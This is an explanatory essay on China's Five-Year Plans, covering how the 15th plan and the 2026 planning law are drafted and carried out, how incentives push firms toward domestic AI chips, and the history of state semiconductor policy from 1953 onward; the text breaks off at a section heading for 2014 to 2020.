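# China's Five-Year Plans, Technology Development and AI Competition

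## What a Five-Year Plan is and how it is carried out

A Five-Year Plan sets out the Chinese state's economic and social priorities for the next five years. China launched its first in 1953. The fifteenth, which covers 2026 to 2030, passed the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, on 12 March 2026. Ministries, provincial governments, banks, state investment funds and companies consult the plan when they decide what to build, finance and research. Artificial intelligence (AI) has recently become one of the plan's top priorities. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments on the new plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan.

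The early plans were Soviet-style production orders that set tonnages for steel and head counts for cattle. Today's plan is looser. Hofman (2026), in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, calls it a strategic guide and a way for the Communist Party leadership to coordinate activity across an economy of 1.4 billion people. The document is officially called the Outline, even though it runs to about 80,000 Chinese characters. Hofman attributes the name to its place above many other plans, since every ministry, province and municipality writes its own based on the national one. Little of the Outline is numerical. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, counts 20 headline targets with numbers and 22 boxes that list more than a hundred groups of projects, ranging from vague goals such as better rare-earth materials to specific ones such as a rail line between two named cities.

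### One plan from start to finish

Officials start preparing a plan while the previous one is still running. In December 2023, midway through the 14th plan, the head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministry that drafts and coordinates the plans, gave a mid-term evaluation to the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions. Zuo and He reported in the *South China Morning Post* that 16 of the 20 main goals were meeting or ahead of expectations, despite "technological chokepoints". The environmental goals lagged. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, attributed this in *I find your lack of progress disturbing* (2024) to local governments having spent most of the period fighting the pandemic and then trying to revive their economies.

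The Party then sets the direction of the next plan. In July 2024 its Central Committee, which has about two hundred senior members, passed a resolution on economic priorities that Harris treats as the first step toward the 15th plan. In January 2025 the Political Bureau, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, decided that the Central Committee would take up the new plan that autumn. A drafting group was formed with Xi Jinping as its chief and Premier Li Qiang among his deputies. Xi (2025) describes the following months in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*. Six teams visited 12 provinces and regions, central departments studied 35 topics, and an online consultation drew more than three million comments, which staff condensed into some 1,500 suggestions. In August the group sent a draft to selected Party members, retired leaders and the minor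 parties, received 452 opinions and made 218 changes.

The Central Committee adopted the document on 23 October 2025 after more than eight months of drafting, according to Xinhua's *Key things to know about formulation of recommendations for China's 15th five-year plan* (2025). State media translate its title as "Recommendations", while Georgetown University's CSET uses "Proposal" in its translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. The document contains few figures. Xi explained that its objectives were mainly qualitative and that the numbers would come with the Outline.

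Xi presents all this as democracy inside the Party and reports that everyone consulted agreed. Harris grants that the consultation was wide, but says neither the Proposal nor the plan contains radical ideas, such as on who owns rural land or on closing wasteful state companies. He thinks nobody felt confident enough to press for them.

The NDRC and the other ministries turn the Proposal into the Outline. Yan Yilong of Tsinghua University told China Daily after the October meeting that this work had already begun. The draft goes to the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, and then to the legislature, the NPC. The NPC's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee reviews a preliminary version before the session, and provincial delegations review the full draft during it. In March 2026 the NPC approved the Outline by 2,758 votes to one, with two abstentions (Wei, 2026). Harris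 thinks it is a little unfair to call the NPC a "rubber stamp", because it does real work on legislation. Still, the Outline kept to the Proposal's main topics and added detail, so a company that read the Proposal in October had five months' notice of most of what the NPC would approve.

After approval, the NDRC writes "implementation opinions" that divide up the tasks, and each ministry and region then works out its own measures. Ministries issue sector plans, which cover one industry or field in more detail. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes many of the industrial ones. Provinces write their own five-year plans, and some have rules for how to do it. Shanghai passed a 40-article planning regulation in 2025. SHINE's *City passes new urban planning law for long-term development* describes it as an attempt to unify the city's plans and give its legislature a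 firmer basis for checking on them. This process produces a great many plans, and the Outline calls for officials to write fewer and better ones.

Annual plans apply the five-year targets to each year's work. On 5 March 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (2026) told the legislature how the 2025 plan had gone and what it proposed for 2026. The five-year plan says only that growth should stay "within a reasonable range", and the numerical target is set as part of the annual process. Leaders decide the figure each December, and the premier announces it in March. The target for 2026 is 4.5 to 5 percent.

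The government then evaluates the plan at its midpoint, which for the 15th plan should fall around 2028, and again before the period ends. It submits the final report to the NPC with the draft of the next plan.

### Binding and indicative indicators

Box 1, near the front of the Outline, lists the 20 headline indicators and labels each as binding or indicative. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, calls the second kind "anticipatory", but most other writers in English use "indicative". Eight indicators are binding, and they are listed below with the four indicative ones most relevant to technology and growth.

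| Indicator | Latest figure | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 5% | "Reasonable range", set yearly | Indicative |
| Growth of R&D spending | 9.1% | Over 7% a year | Indicative |
| High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16 | Over 22 | Indicative |
| Core digital industries, share of GDP | 10.5% | 12.5% | Indicative |
| Average schooling of working-age people | 11.3 years | 11.7 years | Binding |
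| Carbon dioxide per unit of GDP | Down 17.7% over 2021–25 | Down 17% over 2026–30 | Binding |
| Non-fossil share of energy use | 21.7% | 25% | Binding |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) in city air | 28 μg/m³ | Under 27 μg/m³ | Binding |
| Surface water of good quality | 80% | 85% | Binding |
| Forest coverage | 25.1% | 25.8% | Binding |
| Grain production capacity | 695 million tonnes | About 725 million tonnes | Binding |
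| Energy production capacity (coal equivalent) | 5.13 billion tonnes | 5.8 billion tonnes | Binding |

Chapter 62, the last in the Outline, prescribes different treatment for binding and indicative indicators. For binding indicators and tasks in public services, environmental protection and security, the government breaks the target down and makes a named government or ministry responsible for each part. For indicative indicators and tasks in industrial development and restructuring, the government creates favourable policies, institutions and laws and expects the economy to achieve the goals under those conditions.

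The division between binding and indicative targets roughly follows what officials can control. A province can protect farmland and shut a polluting boiler, but it can't order a private company to discover something. So grain capacity is binding, while all three innovation indicators, including R&D growth, are indicative, even though self-reliance in technology is among the plan's central aims. Box 1 has no indicator for chip output, computing capacity or AI model performance.

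Binding targets can be modest. The PM2.5 target requires a reduction of only a little over one microgram in five years. The carbon target covers emissions intensity, or emissions divided by GDP, so total emissions can still rise. If the economy grew by 4.5 to 5 percent a year and intensity fell by exactly 17 percent, emissions in 2030 would be about 3 to 6 percent higher than in 2025. The indicative R&D target is arguably more demanding. Growth of 7 percent a year, which the plan measures at constant prices, compounds to about 40 percent over five years, though this is also slower than the 9.1 percent growth of 2025. Binding status does not guarantee a result either, since the environmental goals that lagged at the 2023 evaluation were also binding.

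Whether the plans have become less binding depends on how one counts the indicators. Hofman finds 33 indicators in the 13th plan, for 2016 to 2020, almost 60 percent of them binding, and 21 in the new plan, under 40 percent of them binding. Harris finds 25 in the 13th plan, ten of them binding, and 20 in the new one, eight of them binding, so the binding share stays at 40 percent. Hofman counts an indicator with two parts as two, which probably explains much of the difference in the totals but does not obviously explain the difference in the binding share. Both find that the new plan has fewer indicators than the 13th.

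### How a priority turns into money

Under Chapter 62, projects follow from the plan, and money and land are then allocated to those projects. The plan is carried out through several channels, which differ in whom they can compel.

The budget is the most direct way to carry out the plan. Central government money goes first to the major tasks, policies and projects named in the plan, as the 2026 planning law requires. Neither the law nor Chapter 62 sets amounts, so the yearly budget still determines how much each priority receives. Officials must also speed up land approvals for the plan's major projects and give them priority for sites. For individual major projects, the central government guarantees the land, which removes a common local obstacle.

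Guidance funds are state-sponsored funds that buy shares in firms in favoured industries, often alongside private money. The best known is the Big Fund, the national fund for chips, which the state has raised in three phases since 2014. Companies can turn down a guidance fund's investment.

Bank lending is much larger. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, reports that major Chinese banks began to step up lending to technology firms in March 2026, some with a target of around 30 percent growth in loans to innovative companies. Loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025. The Outline calls for financial policy to "actively support" the plan's key areas, softer language than it uses for the budget. But the state owns the largest banks and regulates the rest, so banks are unlikely to treat this support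 as optional.

Firms can claim tax deductions for research they choose themselves, without being selected by officials. Under a 2023 rule, most companies may deduct twice their research spending from taxable income. At the standard 25 percent tax rate, a profitable firm that spends 100 yuan on research saves 50 yuan in tax, compared with 25 yuan under an ordinary deduction.

The state acts as a customer through public procurement. Ministries, public hospitals and universities can favour domestic products when they compare bids, and the 15th plan adds support for government purchases of computing services. Procurement rules are binding on the officials who do the buying, but for companies that hope to sell, they are an incentive. Cheap electricity is another incentive, usually offered by a local government that wants to attract a data centre or factory.

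Finally, the plan is carried out through officials' careers. Hofman explains that its indicators help shape the performance targets of officials and Party cadres at every level, and that promotion depends on meeting those targets. He considers this a powerful way to steer the government, and it extends beyond the eight binding indicators. Economists have long described the system as a tournament in which local leaders compete for promotion on a few measurable results. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) summarises the argument of Zhou Li'an of Peking University that growth used to decide this contest, but officials now have many objectives, and a serious environmental or safety failure can rule out a candidate whatever else he has achieved. Some officials try to excel at everything, while others, in Zhou's phrase, "lie flat" and do as little as they can.

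Officials' career incentives can also produce poor results. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional digital targets, often without asking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone needed the capacity. In response, the 15th plan gives central planners more say over where such centres are built.

The plan's commands apply to officials, through binding indicators, budget priority, land allocation, procurement rules and performance appraisals. The government mostly offers companies incentives, in the form of capital, credit, tax relief, orders and cheap power. Companies may decline them, but must then compete with rivals who accept. State-owned banks fall between the two groups because they are formally commercial but answer to the people who wrote the plan.

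### The planning law of March 2026

On 12 March 2026, the NPC passed both the plan and the National Development Planning Law. NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026) identifies the law as the first statute on how China drafts, approves and carries out its five-year plans. Much of the law's content is older. A joint opinion of the Party and the State Council had set out rules for drafting and implementation in 2018, and the NPC Standing Committee had overhauled its own oversight rules in 2021. Other steps, including the Party's Proposal, were custom.

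The law is also the first in China to give detailed roles to Party documents and Party bodies. It requires the State Council to organise the drafting of each plan on the basis of the Proposal. The Party leadership considers the draft before the legislature sees it, and must agree to the mid-term evaluation, the final evaluation and any amendment before the government sends them on. All of this was already customary, and the law now requires it.

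China Policy, a research consultancy, interprets the law as centralising planning. It says local governments and ministries used to adjust plans when leaders changed, and ambitious local officials launched showpiece projects on borrowed money that never appeared in the official accounts. The law restricts much of this by requiring sector and local plans to agree with the national plan in their goals, direction and major projects, and by forbidding changes to the national plan outside the statutory procedure.

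The drafting history supports the reading that the law centralises planning. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) prints the final text beside the drafts of April, September and December 2025. Under the first draft, provinces only had to follow the law's procedures by analogy. The final Article 36 requires each province to send its draft plan to the NDRC for alignment and to file the approved version there afterwards. The final text also adds the old slogan that the whole country should act as "one chessboard". Article 36 also requires local governments to suit their plans to local conditions, so the centralisation has limits, at least on paper.

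Parts of China Policy's account go further than the law. It describes a shift from the reform years, when localities chose what to try and Beijing approved the successes afterwards, towards pilots whose scope and tools the centre fixes in advance. That may well be the trend, but none of the law's 38 articles regulates local pilots. China Policy also writes that officials who fail to execute the plan now face legal penalties. Article 35 is vaguer. It holds officials responsible "according to law" if they abuse their power, neglect their duties or practise favouritism in planning work, and leaves the penalties to other laws. China Policy itself lists weak standards of accountability among the gaps, along with an underdeveloped link between plans and budgets and no settled way to resolve conflicts between ministries.

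#### Changing a plan before it ends

A plan can lawfully change partway through. Articles 20 and 21 set the procedure, and Chapter 62 of the Outline repeats most of it:

1. An evaluation finds that the plan needs adjustment.
2. The State Council draws up a proposal.
3. The Party Central Committee agrees to it.
4. The NPC Standing Committee examines and approves it.
5. The government publishes the change promptly, and the next full session of the NPC receives a report.

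The full NPC, which meets once a year, does not have to vote. The Standing Committee meets far more often, so a change could take effect within months if the leadership wanted it. The law doesn't limit the grounds for amendments or confine them to the mid-term evaluation. It also provides for continuous monitoring and assessment, which could supply the finding in the first step, but the main constraint is the third step.

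Many changes in direction do not require amending the plan. The government sets new annual targets, and the law lets ministries adjust sector plans as circumstances require. Most of the plan's language on technology is loose enough to allow a shift in emphasis. Amendment matters mainly for the numbers in Box 1 and the projects named in the Outline.

#### Does the law reduce public oversight?

Five days after the vote, Trivium China published a note titled *New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation* (2026). The law's article on mid-term evaluations partly supports this view. The September and December drafts required the government to publish the evaluation report, the Standing Committee's comments and its own response to them. The final version requires publication "in an appropriate manner", which could allow the government to publish a summary instead. The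 earlier drafts also required the government to give the NPC an explanation of how it had drafted the plan, while the final law names only the evaluation of the previous plan "and other relevant materials".

Although weaker than its second and third drafts, the final law is still stronger than the first, of April 2025, which did not require the mid-term evaluation to be published. It also requires public consultation and states that the published evaluation is open to supervision by society. Zhou Guangquan, a deputy director of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, counts stronger legislative review and public disclosure among the law's achievements, according to China Policy's *National Development Planning Law* (2026). Much will depend on how officials use the word "appropriate", and the early signs aren't encouraging. Wei noted after the session that the NPC had yet to release several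 of the reports that accompany new laws, although its own rules require it to publish them promptly.

### From a sentence in the plan to a company's choice of chip

The use of Chinese-made AI chips shows how the channels work together. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management traces the connection in the DigiChina forum, starting with three phrases in the 15th plan. They call for government purchases of computing services, a "self-reliant and controllable" ecosystem of software and hardware, and more public procurement of products that embody Chinese innovation, but they do not require anyone to buy a particular chip.

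Sun reports that, as a next step, the Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 percent price discount for domestic products when public bodies evaluate bids. If a foreign server cost 100 yuan and a comparable Chinese one cost 120, the buyer would score the Chinese bid at 96 yuan and choose it, but would still pay 120. A domestic supplier could charge up to 25 percent more than a foreign rival without losing on price.

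Subsidies also cover electricity, which data centres use in large amounts to train and run AI models. According to Sun, subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors, and provinces and cities have added their own incentives. A less efficient chip needs more power for the same work, so cheaper electricity offsets part of its higher running cost, which a discount on the chip alone would not reduce.

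On Sun's account, the state shapes the conditions, and companies follow its priorities for commercial reasons before anyone requires them to. Alibaba Cloud has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design and built clusters of domestic chips that serve more than 400 clients, because, Sun argues, the subsidies make it cheaper to offer its own chips and cloud together. Zhipu AI, a developer of language models, adapted its GLM models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon because compatibility with domestic hardware had become a practical condition for large public contracts. Sun also cites DeepSeek, which lets others download and run its models for free. He regards this as a commercial bet that, with computing power scarce, a firm may do better by competing on efficiency and letting its models spread, which happens to fit the plan's support for open-source software.

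The account explains the mechanism persuasively but is less convincing about how much of the result to credit to the plan. Zhipu did its work before the plan was final, and DeepSeek released R1, Sun's main example, in January 2025, before Xi's drafting group first met. Companies may plausibly have anticipated the plan, since the Party publishes its direction months ahead and self-reliance has been policy for years. But American export controls had also made the best foreign chips hard to buy, so a Chinese firm that needed computing power would have looked at domestic suppliers with or without a discount. Sun's figures show which way the incentives push companies, but they can't separate the effect of those incentives from that of the chip shortage.

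He ends by questioning the incentives themselves, which reward firms for using domestic hardware whether or not it is good. If the chips that the subsidies favour turn out to be a technical dead end, the same incentives will have led many firms to adopt them at once.

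## From Soviet-style targets to state guidance, 1953 to 2013

Under the First Five-Year Plan, for 1953 to 1957, the state owned most large factories, or soon would, and told them what to make, so officials did not need price discounts or cheap electricity to steer companies. China took the method from the Soviet Union, and Harris repeats a saying that the plan was made "half in Moscow, half in Beijing".

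Planners in Beijing set output totals for steel, coal, cloth and many other goods, and the industrial ministries divided these into quotas for individual factories. Factories could not freely buy their inputs, so the planners allocated those too. For each important material, they drew up a balance of expected supply against users' total needs and adjusted the quotas until the two matched. If a steel mill missed its quota, a machine works might run short and miss its own, so managers had good reason to hoard materials and argue for easy targets. The state also controlled investment, credit, prices and foreign trade.

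The plan centred on 156 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had agreed to help build, about 150 of which went ahead. They included steelworks, power stations and factories for trucks, aircraft and weapons. Soviet engineers supplied designs, equipment and training, and China paid part of the cost from farm surpluses. The plan did well by its own targets. Steel output passed five million tonnes in 1957, against a target of about four million.

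Brødsgaard notes in *China's 13th Five-Year Plan* that the leadership suspended planning during the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1960, Mao Zedong's attempt at rapid industrialisation, which ended in famine. Officials later resumed writing plans but carried them out only intermittently during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976.

### The science plan of 1956 and the bomb

In 1956 the State Council brought scientists together to outline a separate plan for science, covering the twelve years to 1967. It listed semiconductors, the materials from which chips are made, as a key priority, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019). Five major universities soon began to offer degrees in the field, and from 1960 a state factory in Wuxi, No. 742, trained many of the industry's first experts.

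China pursued nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites in the same years, and more urgently after the Soviet Union withdrew its specialists in 1960. In 1962 the Party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that could order ministries, the army, research institutes and provinces to hand over people and materials. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. Officials later called this approach the "whole-of-nation" system, in which the leadership picks one goal, puts someone in charge who outranks the ministries, and gives the project first claim on whatever it needs.

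The system suited weapons, because their only customer needed few of them and cared little about the price. A chip industry has to make millions of identical parts cheaply and with few defects, and replace them with better ones every couple of years. China made its first integrated circuit, a chip with several components on one piece of material, in 1965, seven years after Texas Instruments made the first. VerWey judges that China's chip industry was then far ahead of Taiwan's and South Korea's. But state laboratories did the research while factories elsewhere did the manufacturing, and the two exchanged little. Most of the roughly 40 factories operating in the 1970s made simple diodes and transistors.

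The industry also lost a generation of engineers to the Cultural Revolution. Jackson Hu, a former head of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, makes this point in the South China Morning Post's *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance*. He started high school in Taiwan in 1967, and by 1978, when mainland students his age were only just returning to finish school, he had a doctorate in computer science and a job in Silicon Valley.

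### What reform removed from planning

Market reform in China began after the Ten-Year Plan for 1976 to 1985 collapsed at the end of 1978. Naughton (2021), in *Bringing the Economy to Life*, describes how leaders had revived the plan, which relied on imported factories paid for with oil exports. In July 1977 they proposed to import $6.5 billion worth of plant. A year later the figure was $80 billion, although foreign reserves could cover only five and a half days of imports. The oil ministry then found that it could not increase exports at all. After the plan collapsed, the leadership turned to loosening controls on farmers and, later, firms.

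Planners kept writing five-year plans and still misjudged the economy, but now they underestimated its growth. The Sixth Plan (1981 to 1985) assumed annual growth of 4 percent in both industry and agriculture, and the actual rates were 12 and 8 percent. The Eighth (1991 to 1995) projected that the economy would grow by about a third in five years, but it grew by 76 percent. Naughton says that by the mid-1990s each of the last four plans had been abandoned halfway, and policymakers had almost lost faith in five-year planning.

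China phased out planning by command in stages. From 1984 the central ministries allocated far fewer materials, though they kept direct control of sectors the leadership considered vital. In late 1993 the Central Committee told planners to work with markets and to stop giving orders to departments and regions. *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012* (Heilmann and Melton, 2013) describes how this changed the Ninth Plan, for 1996 to 2000. The plan's targets were forecasts for the whole economy, and it no longer listed individual projects, apart from a few very large investments. Zhu Rongji, premier from 1998 to 2003, then abolished compulsory economic targets.

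Zhu also dismantled much of the planning bureaucracy. He closed most industrial ministries, turned 242 of their research institutes into independent enterprises and cut the staff of the main economic agencies by 41 percent. He moved responsibility for industrial policy from the planning commission to another body. That body never made any industrial policy, according to Naughton (2021) in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy*, which includes the chapter on the failed plans.

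Planners still set priorities for several years ahead and worked to get ministries and provinces to follow them. The state also continued to fund research, partly through a programme that scientists had prompted. In March 1986 several veterans of the weapons and satellite programmes wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, warning that China was falling behind in advanced technology. Deng approved, and the government drew up the 863 programme, named after the year and month of the letter. It covered seven fields, including biotechnology, space, automation and information technology, where one theme was intelligent computers.

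Some of the people who had worked on the bomb proposed the 863 programme, but it used different methods. It spread money over many projects and research groups, and over the following decade China awarded a growing share of its research grants through competition and outside review. Naughton regards the reforms of 1986 mainly as a better way to distribute a research budget that stayed small until well into the 2000s.

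The official word for the plans changed later than the practice. The old word, *jihua*, suggested orders. Planners had wanted to replace it in time for the Tenth Plan (2001 to 2005), but top leaders approved the change only for the Eleventh (2006 to 2010), which became a *guihua*, a word closer to "guideline" or "programme". English writers mostly still say "plan". Despite the softer name, the Eleventh Plan introduced eight binding targets. These applied to governments, unlike the old quotas, which applied to factories.

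### Projects 908 and 909

Chipmaking was one of the few industries in which the central government kept trying to pick firms and build factories throughout the reform years. By 1985 state factories had bought 24 second-hand production lines from abroad for 1.3 billion yuan. Only one, Wuxi's No. 742, met its production targets. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips 10 to 15 years out of date and discarding more than half as defective. Officials concluded that they had spread the money too thinly, and they cut the number of enterprises they supported from more than 30 to five.

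Two large projects followed. The table shows them alongside figures from *Export Controls* (2002), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The study measures progress by feature size, the width of the smallest structures a factory can make, in micrometres (µm). Smaller is better, and 1 µm equals 1,000 nanometres, the unit the industry now uses to name its process nodes.

| | Project 908 | Project 909 |
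|---|---|---|
| Plan period | Eighth, 1991–95 | Ninth, 1996–2000 |
| Chinese firm | Huajing, Wuxi | Hua Hong, Shanghai |
| Foreign partner | Lucent (US) | NEC (Japan) |
| Money | 2 billion yuan | 9.6 billion yuan |
| Time to production | About eight years | About three years |
| Feature size of the plant | About 1 µm | 0.5 µm planned, 0.35 µm at opening |
| Best in China and US near the start | 5 and 1 µm (1986) | 3 and 0.35 µm (1994–95) |
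| Best in China and US near the end | 0.8 and 0.25 µm (1997) | 0.35 and 0.18 µm (1999) |

Project 908 was meant to turn Huajing, which ran the Wuxi factory, into a leading company that both designed and made chips. Its funding, about $377 million at the exchange rate of the time, was substantial for China, but the project suffered mainly from delay. Officials conceived it around 1990, but production began only around 1998 because they first had to approve the project, find a partner, negotiate for the technology and build the plant. American firms had already reached 1 µm in 1986, according to GAO's figures, so the new factory opened about twelve years behind them.

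Besides the delays, Huajing's engineers did not know what to design. Lucent had supplied a manufacturing process and a design library, a set of ready-made circuit blocks that Huajing could use to build its own chips. The engineers instead copied chips that were already on sale, and the factory stood largely empty. The planners had bought the technology to make chips without asking who would buy the chips. This habit was understandable, because their predecessors had decided where factories' output went.

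Project 909 avoided the first mistake. The State Council approved it on 29 March 1996, and the company that would run it received its charter eleven days later. Sanford (1997) interviewed the company's president, Lu De Chun, for *China's major foundry* while the foundations were being laid. Lu planned to start with 6,000 eight-inch wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month and reach 20,000 by the end of 1999. He wanted to make chips for smart cards, communications equipment and appliances such as air conditioners. He was still looking for a foreign partner.

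The partner he found, NEC, made DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, so the Shanghai factory's product changed to DRAM. NEC copied the layout of one of its existing plants and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. VerWey credits these terms with getting chips to market on time, but points out that they also limited how much the Chinese side learned. DRAM was also risky to depend on, since one maker's chips are much like another's and prices swing sharply. When the world market fell, Hua Hong lost 700 million yuan in 2002. It later changed its partner and its business.

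Scholars disagree on how well the project went. VerWey writes that production began on schedule, while Naughton describes delays and cost overruns but doesn't call it an abject failure. Both could be right if VerWey means the first chips and Naughton the whole investment. Project 909 was clearly quicker than Project 908, and it left a company that survived. That company, Hua Hong, became a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) still counts it among China's leading chip firms, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* places its expansion in older, "mature" process nodes. The project gave the state a lasting manufacturer but not the independent technology it had wanted. The central government made no comparable investment in chip production for more than a decade.

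Yet China's gap with the leaders narrowed fastest in these same years. GAO estimates that it fell from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less by 2002. A trade article in Semiconductor Digest from about the same time put China two generations behind, but it used a different benchmark. It compared the 0.18 µm equipment that Chinese foundries were installing with the sub-0.1 µm processes their rivals were moving toward, while GAO compared China with what was then in commercial production.

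On either measure, much of the progress came from outside the two projects. In 2000 the government opened the chip industry to private and foreign investors and offered tax breaks to firms regardless of ownership. That year Richard Chang, a Taiwanese engineer who had worked at Texas Instruments, founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai as a wholly foreign-owned foundry. It recruited ethnic Chinese engineers from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore, began volume production in 2002 and became China's most advanced chipmaker. By 2003 eight new chip plants were starting operations and another 13 were under construction, all of them private or foreign-invested.

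The state supported SMIC with a five-year tax holiday, tariff exemptions and loans from state banks. But officials had set terms that any qualified firm could use, rather than choosing the firm, the product and the partner themselves. Li reaches a similar view in *Lessons from Success & Failure*, based on histories of Chinese telecoms and chip companies, and finds that some of the successes were hardly planned.

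### The science plan of 2006 and the emerging industries

Under Wen Jiabao, who succeeded Zhu as premier in 2003, China reversed its retreat from industrial policy, which most observers had expected to continue. The Medium- and Long-Term Program for science and technology, covering 2006 to 2020, marked the change. It introduced the slogan "indigenous innovation" and set three targets for 2020: spending 2.5 percent of GDP on research and development, lowering dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent, and getting 60 percent of growth from higher productivity.

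Much of the text could have come from Zhu's government, since it treated companies as the main innovators and was vague about how the state would help them. A follow-up document listed 99 policy measures and named an agency responsible for each, with 29 going to the NDRC and 25 to the Ministry of Finance. This put economic ministries, which had economic interests and the power to influence firms, in charge of what had begun as a plan for scientists.

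The programme also created sixteen "megaprojects", which take up one page of its 39-page text. They revived chipmaking, nuclear reactors and large airliners, the three kinds of venture that Zhu had wound down. Two of the megaprojects concerned chips. The larger had an estimated 100 billion yuan for communications chips, other core electronic components and basic software. The other had 18 billion yuan for manufacturing, and was meant to bring a 90 nm process into industrial use, build sample machines for 60 nm, and master the key technologies for 45 nm.

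These aims were modest by world standards. Intel began selling 45 nm processors in late 2007, before the megaprojects had spent much money. GAO (2008) found China one generation behind the United States, about the same gap as in 2002. The important change was that the manufacturing megaproject paid Chinese firms and institutes to learn to build the equipment used inside a factory, whereas Project 909 had brought in a complete factory from abroad.

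The megaprojects partly copied the whole-of-nation system. Each had a leading group, usually under a vice-minister, and a chief engineer. The space programme ran as one integrated effort with a clear goal. According to Naughton, the core electronics megaproject was in practice a funding agency that gave contracts to many companies and institutes. He also notes that the design did not settle how the resulting technology would reach businesses, which was the old weakness of the state laboratories.

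The megaprojects spent only 6 billion yuan in 2008. Spending jumped to 33 billion in 2009 as the government rushed to stimulate the economy after the global financial crisis, then levelled off at around 45 to 50 billion a year. In response to the crisis, Wen argued that great slumps in the past had led to technological revolutions, that the countries which mastered the new technologies had come out ahead, and that China had missed four such chances since the 1700s.

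The State Council adopted the resulting "strategic emerging industries" programme in October 2010. It named seven broad sectors, including new-generation information technology, biotechnology and new-energy vehicles, and divided them into 20 industries. Unlike the earlier chip projects, the programme was based on the reasoning that China would always be chasing firms with decades of experience in established industries, but that nobody yet had such a lead in new ones. The NDRC, which led the drafting, stretched this idea somewhat by adding high-end machinery, much of which was neither new nor emerging.

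The state paid for the megaprojects directly, but expected its own budget to cover only 5 to 15 percent of the cost of the emerging industries. It planned to attract the rest from bank loans, stock and bond markets and investment funds by offering tax breaks and favourable rules. The State Council approved the programme a week before the Central Committee adopted its Proposal for the Twelfth Five-Year Plan, and ministries wrote roughly two dozen matching sector plans. National bodies issued 439 separate policies for these industries between January 2011 and June 2014. Naughton considers it impossible to estimate what the whole effort cost because it used so many instruments.

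### Was planning reinvented, or did it come back?

Heilmann, a German political scientist, and Melton, then at the US State Department, argued in 2013 that the Chinese government had rebuilt planning, starting in 1993, as a way to coordinate policy. They rejected the view that China had moved from plan to market and that its plans were a relic. They described a five-year plan as a cycle of drafting, local experiment, evaluation and revision, carried out through thousands of lower-level plans and tied to officials' careers.

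Their main example is energy. The Eleventh Plan set a binding target to cut energy use per unit of GDP by 20 percent. One of the supporting policies began as a 2003 trial in Shandong province, where officials signed energy-saving contracts with individual firms. Planners adopted the idea in a long-term energy plan in 2004 and extended it to the country's thousand largest energy users in 2006. Several ministries then received defined tasks, and every province received its own target. The country achieved a cut of about 19 percent.

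Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in the same journal. *The Return of Planning in China* (Naughton 2013) praises their research but objects that they never define planning. It borrows a distinction from the Chinese economist Wu Jinglian. A plan can be the mechanism that allocates resources, as in the 1950s, or a set of policies aimed at some result, which any market economy may have. The first kind did end in 1993, which Naughton considers the most important economic change of the period. The government spent the following decade building markets, and had too little revenue for large schemes anyway. Planning returned only after 2003, once revenue had recovered.

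Naughton is also unconvinced by the energy case. After the plan had begun, statisticians raised the figure for energy use in 2005, the base year, by 5 percent. If the old base was 100, a 20 percent cut now meant reaching 84 instead of 80. He does not think anyone faked the result, and the old figures had probably missed some coal. But China had cut its energy intensity by similar amounts in most earlier five-year periods. More seriously, officials met the target without achieving its larger aim of moving the economy away from heavy industry. Heilmann and Melton concede much of this last point.

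The two sides are closer on industrial policy than their titles suggest. Heilmann and Shih (2013), in *The Rise of Industrial Policy in China, 1978-2012*, counted the national programmes issued by the State Council and found only scattered ones between 1989 and 2004, a marked rise after that and a surge from 2009. Naughton's chronology is nearly the same, but he gives less weight to their explanation for the surge. In the 1980s Chinese planners closely studied how Japan had guided its industries, and young officials who joined the planning commission late in that decade came to believe that China could do the same. These officials spent years writing studies and draft programmes that were not acted on, so they had a policy ready when new leaders wanted one.

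The record on technology fits Naughton's dates better. Heilmann and Melton's best evidence that planning worked as coordination comes from the 2006 plan, and for Zhu's years they mostly report the removal of powers. Chips fit neither account well, since Projects 908 and 909 were the most direct kind of industrial policy and fell in the middle of the supposed gap. But Heilmann and Melton explain, as the dates alone do not, how the leadership had a programme running within a few years of deciding to back particular industries again. It could work through a planning system that already linked ministries, provinces and promotions.

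Heilmann and Melton differ most from Naughton on whether the planning system was good for China. They argue that it could adapt in ways Soviet planning could not. Naughton warned in 2013 that adding plan upon plan could distort markets and hold back productivity, though he allowed that the truth lay somewhere between their account and his. By 2021 he was blunter, answering "none" when he asked how much of China's success up to 2005 came from planning and industrial policy. His answer depends on a narrow definition of industrial policy and does not cover the much larger programmes that came afterwards.

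## Chips from 2014 to 2020: the Big Fund and Made in China 2025

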